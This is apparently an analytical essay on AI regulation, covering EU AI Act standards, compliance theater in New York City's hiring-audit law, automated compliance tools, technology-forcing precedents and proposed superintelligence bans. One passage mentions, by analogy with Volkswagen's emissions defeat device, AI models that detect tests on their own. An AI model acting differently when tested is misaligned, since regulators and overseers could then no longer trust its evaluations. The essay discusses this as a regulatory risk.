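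CEN and CENELEC keep their working drafts confidential until the public enquiry, but the Commission's request shows what the drafts should contain. The request allows specifications based on technology, processes or methods, and it requires objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable". The standards must require providers to choose and declare their own accuracy metrics and levels, and to measure them reliably. They have to set metrics for particular types of system only where this is justified. The drafts are therefore likely to contain mostly processes, with some common measurements. One of the drafts on Luxembourg's list covers how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision, where people can often label the right answer.

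Suppose two companies sell hiring tools. One declares 92% accuracy because its tool agrees with recruiters' past decisions 92% of the time. The other declares 70% because 70% of the candidates its tool recommended were still in the job a year later. Both companies have selected, measured and declared a metric. An employer cannot tell from the figures which tool is better, and the first tool may have scored well by copying the recruiters' prejudices.

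A process standard still has some value because it makes each company state what it measured, so an employer or regulator can see that the two figures mean different things. It also avoids setting a bad threshold, which could be worse than having none if companies optimised their tools for a test that did not reflect real work. But if following the process is enough for a presumption of conformity, a company could gain that protection without showing that its tool selects good candidates.

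The request also ties the standards to the state of the art, which does not necessarily include experimental research. A committee that writes down what practitioners can already do cannot be expected to develop the capabilities they lack.

### Who chooses the numbers

Some thresholds depend on values as much as on science. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a hiring procedure needs scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Under this rule, a tool that shortlists 50% of men needs scrutiny if it shortlists 38% of women, a ratio of 76%, but not if it shortlists 41%, a ratio of 82%. Statisticians can calculate the ratio, but no experiment shows that 80% is the right limit.

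If a European standard included such a limit, a private committee would in effect decide how much unequal treatment the law tolerates. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and asked for experts' affiliations and consultants' clients to be published. The Commission replied that, according to a survey of the committee's experts, more than half are independents, academics, or from civil society organisations or public authorities. This does not fully answer the complaint, because outsiders cannot check whom the independents work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

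The Commission also defended industry's role, because companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. Applying its usual rules on conflicts of interest would exclude experts from the companies that build AI systems. There are some checks on industry's influence. A trade union representative leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and an organisation for small businesses chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after it is listed, and the Commission can then withdraw the listing. But the Commission does not believe it is entitled to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the law and the proper procedure.

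The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had nevertheless asked for more openness.

Access to the finished text is a separate problem. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the German version of EN 18286 from €149.80. A company can easily afford this, but the price is a real obstacle for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the employer's supplier had to do. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for listed standards, so people should be able to request EN 18286 from it. It does not accept it for drafts and minutes,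 which have no legal effect yet. As a result, the public can comment during the enquiry but cannot follow most of the discussion in which the experts make their choices.

### Whether waiting weakens the law

Postponement can permanently reduce protection because systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt. Under recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the duties. Under the original timetable, only tools on the market before August 2026 would have been exempt.

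The postponement leaves the requirements for high-risk systems largely the same, so calling all of it deregulation would go too far. Some critics object that the requirements have changed so little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has only given itself more time. The extra time helps if the standards arrive and companies can use them, but it doesn't help with a requirement that no standard can make achievable.

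The usual argument for leaving technical content to standards is that experts can revise a standard faster than legislators can amend a statute. This argument is strong in AI, where a test method can be out of date within a year. JTC 21 has promised to start on the next version of a fast-tracked standard as soon as the standard is published, using the comments it did not have time to address.

The AI Act's history so far gives little support to the argument that standards can be updated faster than laws. The first standard gained legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request, while the Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. The comparison favours the legislature, however, because it was amending an existing law under pressure from a deadline, and passing the Act itself had taken more than three years. Revising a standard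 should also be quicker than writing the first version, but nobody has yet revised a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

### What a code of practice can replace

Codes of practice have been much quicker to write. Independent experts wrote the code on AI-generated content in about seven months and the one for general-purpose models in less than a year. However, both have less legal force than a standard.

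| Instrument | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of conformity after listing |
| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Knowledge of how the Commission reads the law |

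According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission presents the code for general-purpose models as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The comparison is reasonable for a company's daily work, because a code can specify what to test, what to document and when to report. Article 53 lets providers rely on an adequate code until a harmonised standard is available.

In a dispute, the authority presumes that a provider complied if it followed a listed standard. A provider that followed a code can offer this as evidence, but the authority may still conclude that the law required more. The Digital Omnibus confirmed the codes' limited status when it removed the Commission's power to approve them through binding legislation. According to recital 41, such approval is not strictly necessary because the codes do not grant a presumption of conformity.

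Neither code covers the duties for high-risk systems. If the remaining standards are late again, a company that sells hiring tools will have to rely on its own evidence and the Commission's guidance. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin, to issue guidance on how providers should plan to monitor their systems after sale.

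## Compliance on paper

A company that has to supply its own evidence can nearly always produce documents, whether or not it has the ability that the law presupposes. Compliance theater is the name for documents and procedures that satisfy the form of a duty without securing what the duty is for. Suppose a law requires employers to test their hiring software for bias. Four employers might respond like this:

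| What the employer does | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Tests the tool with the best methods available and publishes what they could not measure | Honest partial compliance |
| Chooses a test that is unlikely to find bias and presents the result as proof of fairness | Compliance theater |
| Gives the tool's score slightly less weight, so that the law no longer covers it | Lawful use of a narrow definition |
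| Uses a tool that the law covers and never tests it | Plain breach |

Compliance theater can be lawful and doesn't require bad faith, since the staff who write the documents may believe in them. When nobody has the technical capability a law presupposes, compliance theater is easy to confuse with honest partial compliance, because neither achieves everything the law requires. A recruiter's signature on every rejection could be the best check available or a formality, depending on whether the recruiter has the time and information to disagree.

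### How procedures come to count as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of this process from American law on workplace discrimination. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out its steps. A law states a goal, such as equal treatment, but leaves open what an employer must do. Compliance staff interpret it and tend to favour efficiency and low legal risk. They create visible structures such as training courses, written policies and diversity offices. Once most large employers have these, judges start to treat them as good practice and then as evidence that an employer obeyed the law. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the companies shape the law that is supposed to govern them.

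*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance inside organisations and influenced how judges understood compliance. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and found that employers did much better when judges relied on the existence of such procedures without examining them. This doesn't prove that deference caused the result, since a judge who already thinks a claim is weak may be less inclined to examine the employer's procedures.

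Waldman applied the theory to privacy law after interviewing engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software. Some requirements, such as "privacy by design", are so unclear that company staff largely decide what they mean. Clearer requirements often concern process, so software can generate the required records without making anyone's data safer. Waldman acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers. Interviews are good evidence of how paperwork comes to replace protection, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

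The problem is worse when nobody knows how to achieve what an AI law requires. An employer in one of Edelman's cases could have promoted people fairly, but even a company that sincerely wants to comply with such an AI law may have only a procedure to offer, and a judge has no better measure to compare it with.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing these requirements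 in July 2023.

The audit itself needs only simple arithmetic. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

The auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not for age or disability. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. Candidates must be able to request an alternative selection process, but under the city's rules, employers don't have to provide one.

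The rules also narrow the law's scope. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight is therefore outside the law, but would be covered if it gave the score 51% of the weight.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

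For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in October and November 2023. The students searched as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 a notice. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University students, so it is weak evidence about employers such as restaurants and warehouses.

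The 373 employers without a published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that the definition didn't cover theirs. Others may not have heard of the law, or may still have been looking for an auditor. An employer could also have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't find, or commissioned one and kept it private. Only some of these explanations describe a breach, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

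Employers have a reason to keep a bad audit private. In a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it, which is a plain breach. A low impact ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, and such a case can cost far more than the city's penalties. These are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. If the chance that the city penalises a silent employer is one in 100, the expected cost is less than $5,500. (President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but private lawsuits remain possible.)

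### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

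The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer. The 32 companies the city examined came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its check did not cover employers that had published nothing.

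The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to search for violators on its own initiative or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement in 2026, as did Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits. Even with stricter review of published audits, an employer that publishes nothing would be fairly safe unless somebody complained.

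### How a biased tool can get a good ratio

Local Law 144 doesn't set a target impact ratio, but employers have one in the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Lawful choices about the data can move a tool's ratio across that threshold.

Suppose an employer uses the same tool to screen applicants for engineering and customer service jobs:

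| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Customer service | 140 of 200 (70%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs, and both ratios are below 0.8. After pooling, women have the higher selection rate. The lowest ratio is now the men's, at 0.86, so the audit shows nothing suspicious. This happens because most of the women applied for the job in which the tool selects more people, an effect that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. (Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased.)

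The city's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits and found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. In 62% of the audits, the job could not be identified. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) write that the law also lets auditors leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as they disclose the omission.

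An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the first sample audit in the city's rules, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants. An auditor could therefore omit it, and every remaining ratio would look acceptable. The exception is reasonable, because selecting eight of these women instead of seven would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

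For tools that score candidates, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

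Auditors may use test data if there are not enough real applications. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group, whatever the real tool does.

Another problem, which affected 83% of the audits, is that some applicants don't state their race or sex. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.90. But if the tool also rejected 20 people of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 120 and their ratio 0.75. Using this worst case, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants of unknown race or sex resembled the others.

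Many employers disclosed unfavourable results, so these audits are not all for show. In 53% of them, at least one published ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, but they counted individual ratios in a smaller set of audits, and a single audit can contain dozens.

### Software that checks for compliance

Several companies and researchers now propose automating compliance work. The audit firm Eticas built software for Local Law 144 audits, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the work exposed problems with the law's data requirements, demographic groups and metrics. Automation speeds up the calculation of impact ratios without making them more meaningful.

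Paul and Nandy wrote 43 automatic checks for the EU's AI Act. These go further, because many of them test the system itself. They cut the work of auditing a credit chatbot from 72 hours to 18, and people spent most of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged. The next table shows what some of the checks establish and what they leave open.

| Duty | What the checks can establish | What remains unknown |
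|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The system waits for approval where it should, and reviewers can keep up with the queue | Whether reviewers notice errors |
| Robustness | The system resists enough of the attacks in a test set | Whether it resists new attacks |
| Fairness | Eight features of its answers, such as caution and tone, don't vary with the user's implied background | Whether it is biased in other ways |
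| Transparency | A record exists | Whether an explanation of a particular answer is true |

The threshold for robustness shows how much depends on the company's own figures. Paul and Nandy set it at:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the performance that the provider claims in its documentation, δ is the largest drop it declares acceptable, and the floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or a future standard. Suppose the floor is 60% and two providers each allow a drop of five percentage points. If one claims that its system resists 95% of attacks and the other claims 70%, the first must reach 90% and the second only 65%. The first would therefore fail at 89%, while the second would pass at 66%. A good floor would limit this problem, but no harmonised standard for robustness exists yet. The method does make the provider's choices visible, so an inspector can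 challenge them.

Paul and Nandy exclude registration, quality management and high-risk classification from their checks because these involve organisational procedures or legal judgement. They also exclude the explanation of variable outputs, because they limited the checks to what current open-source tools can test. They warn that passing the checks could create misplaced confidence.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire about accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight, and identifies what is missing. It never examines the AI system itself. The tool is good at simple comparisons, such as whether a company keeps its logs for the required six months. It can also catch some evasive answers, such as a "yes" followed by a note that the feature is on the company's roadmap. On a test with 41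 answers about nine systems, it scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means finding exactly the gaps that two experts had marked. But the experts were also judging written answers. If a company falsely writes that it monitors its system every day, the tool cannot detect this.

Marino and Lane argue that manual compliance work cannot keep up with systems that change constantly, and they propose software with an "Inspector" that finds violations and a "Mechanic" that repairs them. They consider wrongly approving a system an especially serious error, because the Mechanic then makes no repairs. The Inspector would therefore need complete, current and verified information about the system, since without verification it would only check the company's paperwork faster.

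### Why regulators accept documents

Inspecting documents takes much less time than inspecting systems. At 72 hours per audit, an inspector who works 1,600 hours a year could examine about 22 systems like the credit chatbot. If reading a summary takes an hour, the same inspector could read 1,600 a year. A legislature that counts completed inspections will probably get reviews of summaries rather than audits of systems.

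Many regulators also have other work. In 2022, New York's consumer department proposed penalties for misusing hiring tools in the same notice as penalties for selling foie gras and failing to caption films. The proposed fine was $375 for a first hiring-tool violation and $1,500 for a first foie gras violation.

Officials have another reason to accept documents when the technical capability a rule assumes doesn't exist. If no test can show whether an explanation is faithful, an official who rejects a company's account of its explanation method has little evidence to defend that decision in court. It is safer to ask whether the company has a method and follows it.

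In New York, however, the city missed potential violations that it already had the means to find. The Comptroller's staff found many more in the same companies without using any new scientific method. The city had its own enforcement workbook and experts in its technology office, but made little use of either. More careful reading would have helped, though it could not have shown whether a tool was fair to applicants whose data its audit left out.

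### What paperwork can still achieve

Paperwork gives outsiders something to check. Gerchick and colleagues found the randomly generated scores because an auditor had disclosed them. If the law had required employers only to use fair tools and not to publish anything, researchers would have had much less to examine.

Records can also become more useful as technology improves. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after putting it on the market. If somebody invents a better test for bias in 2030, an authority could use the documentation to find out what a company knew in 2028. The authority might be unable to reconstruct individual decisions, because the minimum period for keeping logs is only six months.

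Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must sign a declaration of conformity and thereby takes responsibility for the system's compliance, which makes that responsibility harder to deny. The employee who prepares the declaration also has a reason to ask engineers difficult questions before the product goes on sale.

A company can be liable for a false claim even if nobody could have made it true. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. The AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. These penalties make it risky for a company to claim an ability it lacks, but only if the claim is specific enough to disprove. A regulator could check a claim such as "we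 tested version 3 on 12,000 applications from 2026", but would find it almost impossible to disprove "we take fairness seriously".

### How an outsider can tell the difference

No single sign is conclusive, and an outsider can look for most of them only if the company has published something. These are the most useful ones:

- The document identifies the system, its version, its use and the dates of the data. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find it for 86% of the audits.
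- The test matches the real decision. If an employer interviews the top 10% of candidates, the audit should measure who reaches the top 10%.
- The company counts what it left out, including people with missing data, and shows how much they could change the result. A summary of training data that lists only broad categories fails this test.
- Results are sometimes bad. One auditor in New York declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed one.
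- New versions of the system lead to new tests, and the old results stay available. Some employers and auditors in New York replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it harder to see what had changed.
- The auditor states what access it had, and an independent expert could repeat the work.
- A bad result leads the company to do something expensive, such as withdrawing a tool or delaying a release.

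## Whether the law should demand what does not yet exist

A law that demands an ability nobody has often produces paperwork, but occasionally it leads companies to invent what is missing. Legislators who want that result set a requirement that industry cannot yet meet and a deadline for meeting it, an approach called technology-forcing. Its critics would rather limit the law to achievable duties, ban the product for now, or make companies pay for the harm they cause.

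### Four views and their premises

Supporters of technology-forcing argue that companies spend too little on protections their customers don't pay for. In their view, a deadline backed by a penalty makes research cheaper than failure, and the legislature can move the deadline if the research doesn't succeed. In 1967 the US health secretary testified that emission control for cars had tended to "meander along" until regulation gave it "a good pull". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the testimony in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling on the law that followed.

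Some people would require only what companies can do and regulators can check, and their first concern is compliance. Guha and colleagues would ask of any proposal whether companies can comply, and whether compliance would probably reduce the harm at a feasible cost. If not, they expect the rule to be merely symbolic at best and to have perverse effects at worst. They add that legislators can also misjudge the danger. In 2010, the creation of a cell with synthetic DNA raised fears that amateurs would make bioweapons, but the predicted disasters did not happen.

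The case for prohibition puts the burden of proof on the developer. A drug company must show independent experts that a medicine's benefits justify its risks before selling it. According to Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would apply the same rule to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. On this view, if nobody can produce the evidence yet, the developer should wait rather than expose the public to the risk.

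Supporters of liability argue that a developer understands its own system better than a legislator does, so the law should make the developer pay for harm and let it choose the precautions. One American bill would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, according to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Blackburn's office.

### Cleaner cars by 1975

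In December 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by at least 90% from 1970 levels, starting with the 1975 models. No manufacturer could do this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) translated the percentages into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles. A company could be fined up to $10,000 for each car it sold that did not comply. It could ask for a single one-year suspension if it had tried in good faith and could show that the technology was not available.

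Five manufacturers asked in 1972, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused. The industry and its suppliers had tested about 500 vehicles. Only one met the limits, and none had completed 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore predicted the results with a formula:

50,000-mile emissions = 4,000-mile emissions × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, the EPA used an average factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which assumes the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, its final emissions would be 0.24 with the EPA's factor, well within the limit, but 0.75 with the Academy's, nearly twice the limit.

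The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA in February 1973. The carmakers had to prove that the technology was unavailable. But once they submitted their test data, the EPA had to show that its more optimistic prediction was reliable, and it had not done so.

The judges also compared the harm of wrongly refusing a suspension with the harm of granting a needless one. An EPA official had argued for refusing, because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them but could hardly tighten them again after a needless suspension. The court replied that relaxing the limits late would punish the most diligent company. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the cleaner engines gave worse performance. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last moment so that General Motors could keep selling, Ford would already have equipped its factories to make cars that buyers liked less.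 The court thought a one-year delay would do little environmental damage, since the 1974 models were already much cleaner than older cars.

Ruckelshaus then gave the industry an extra year but set interim limits, as Time reported. This was the first of several delays:

| Date | Decision | Models that had to meet the full cut |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Congress sets the target | 1975 |
| April 1973 | The EPA grants a suspension | 1976 |
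| June 1974 | Congress postpones the target | 1977 |
| March 1975 | The EPA grants another suspension | 1978 |
| August 1977 | Congress postpones the target again | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide |

EPA officials thought the 1975 decision might be their toughest yet, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record. By then there was evidence that the new equipment could itself emit sulphuric acid.

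That equipment was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that uses metals such as platinum to turn the pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had one. The national interim limits, 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide, already required cuts of about 63% and 56% from 1970 levels. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA had ordered the general sale of unleaded petrol from July 1974. Honda developed an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter.

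The law forced the technology into use, although the full cut came five to six years late. It was less effective at reducing nitrogen oxides. The Act required a 90% cut in these by 1976, but Congress weakened the requirement in 1977, and cars did not have to meet the original level until the 1990s.

This history counts against a strict rule that laws should require only proven technology. Such a rule would have prevented Congress from setting the 1975 limits, since the Academy reported in 1972 that the technology to meet them was not available.

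### A fuel that refiners could not buy

In 2007 Congress tried something similar with cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from switchgrass, farm waste and other tough plant material. Refiners and importers had to use more of it each year. Nobody was producing it at commercial scale at the time, according to an appeals court ruling quoted in Petroleum News. If the EPA expected production to fall short of a year's target, it had to lower that year's requirement to the amount it projected.

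The 2012 target for cellulosic biofuel was 500 million gallons. The EPA lowered it to 10.45 million ethanol-equivalent gallons, according to the D.C. Circuit (2013), which heard the oil industry's challenge to the figure. That equaled 8.65 million actual gallons, because the fuel contains more energy per gallon than ethanol. The Energy Information Administration, whose estimate the EPA was supposed to build on, had projected only 6.9 million, according to farmdoc daily (2018). Both projections far exceeded the roughly 20,000 gallons that producers made.

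In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the court struck down the projection. Congress wanted to promote the fuel, but it had asked the EPA for an accurate forecast, so the agency could not bias it upwards to encourage production. The court also rejected the comparison with carmakers, who could develop cleaner cars themselves, because refiners depended on other companies to develop the fuel they had to buy.

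The EPA dropped the 2012 requirement and continued to set later ones far below the statute:

| Year | Gallons in the 2007 law | Gallons the EPA required |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million | 6.5 million |
| 2012 | 500 million | 10.45 million, then none |
| 2014 | 1.75 billion | 33 million |
| 2018 | 7 billion | 288 million |
| 2022 | 16 billion | 630 million |

The 2022 requirement was about 4% of the original target, and even that figure overstates the mandate's success. In 2014 the EPA began to count gas from landfills and similar sources as cellulosic fuel. This gas, which companies had known how to collect for decades, soon supplied nearly all of the total.

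### What separated the two cases

| Condition | Car emissions | Cellulosic biofuel |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams per mile in a standard test | Gallons per year |
| Plausible technical route | Converters worked in prototypes | Pilot plants worked, but not at a competitive cost |
| Firms able to invest | The carmakers that owed the duty | Fuel producers, though refiners owed the duty |
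| Credible penalty | Large fines and loss of sales | Credits that cost 78 cents a gallon in 2012 |
| Adjustable date | Delays with demanding interim limits | Annual cuts to whatever the EPA expected |

Both laws had a measurable target, so having one was not enough for success. Adjusting the requirements worked for carmakers, because the interim limits were still strict enough to make most of them install converters. But it removed most of the pressure on refiners, whose requirement fell almost to zero if nobody built a plant.

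The D.C. Circuit considered it unthinkable that the EPA would penalize the three biggest carmakers by stopping them from selling cars, when about one American job in seven depended on the industry. It held that a limited suspension of a strict rule could make it easier to enforce, because the government would then have an alternative to shutting down an industry or abandoning the rule.

Two cases are too few to establish general conditions, and even a better law might have failed because of the chemistry of plant fibre. But the cases suggest where to look for such conditions in AI.

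### The same conditions applied to AI

The largest AI companies resemble the carmakers, since they have money and do much of the relevant research themselves. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is large enough to matter to them, and the EU has shown that it will move a deadline, as it did when it postponed its high-risk duties. For these companies, the result therefore depends mostly on the target and the technical route.

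| Duty | Result |
|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | Unsuitable for free text until a test can tell a true explanation of one decision from a false one |
| Marking AI output | Suitable for hosted services once regulators adopt a common test of how well marks survive |
| Removing data from a model | Possible with a generous deadline, because recovery attacks provide a target and partial methods exist |
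| Preventing all forbidden output | Unsuitable as a guarantee, but possible as a maximum failure rate under a standard attack |
| Detecting deception | Too early, because nobody has enough confirmed cases from ordinary use to test a detector |

Some AI duties fall on companies that, like refiners, depend on a supplier for the missing technology. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, for example, an employer that rents a closed hiring system must explain the system's role in its decisions, but it cannot invent a better way to explain it. Fining the employer might eventually put pressure on the supplier through lost sales, but a duty on the supplier would apply that pressure directly.

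A measurable target can also encourage cheating. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI regulators would face the same risk from companies that tune a model to a known test, and from models that detect tests on their own. Enforcing such a target for AI would require secret or frequently changing tests, which would make it harder to give companies the fixed goal that carmakers had.

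### Whether AI law has already led to research

The clearest example is the counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017, eight years before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, as a way to explain automated decisions under the GDPR. It has since become a standard method, but it works around the capability gap rather than closing it.

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow released COMPL-AI, a set of tests that translates parts of the AI Act into measurements for language models. They built it largely from existing benchmarks and found that some of the Act's duties had no good benchmark, which is useful for a legislature to know when it is considering a deadline.

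Many papers on machine unlearning cite the right to erasure as their motivation. This is weaker evidence that the law prompted the research, because the researchers might have done the same work without it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015, three years before the GDPR began to apply.

Watermarking is better evidence that a law can spread an existing technique than that it can bring about a new one. Guha and colleagues cited it in 2024 as a requirement that might be impossible to meet, because experts disagreed about whether anyone could mark text reliably. Article 50(2) has since put existing text watermarks into wider use, much as the interim limits put converters into cars. There is little sign so far that an AI law has led to a method that would not otherwise exist.

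### Prohibition until somebody shows safety

AI law already uses prohibition on a small scale. The AI Act bans systems that generate intimate images without consent, which keeps some general image generators off the market until their providers have adequate safeguards. Campaigners want to apply the same idea to superintelligence, where the stakes are much greater and the evidence is harder to obtain.

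In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed it. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders used the same wording to support a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is not law and is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that politicians in the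 United Kingdom are also pursuing a ban.

These proposals differ in what would end the restriction:

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Data centre bill | New AI data centres and upgrades | A comprehensive AI law from Congress |
| Superintelligence bill, permanent part | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Nothing, short of a new law |
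| Superintelligence bill, temporary part | Development of other advanced AI | A working regulator with rules in place |

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and that companies would afterwards need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

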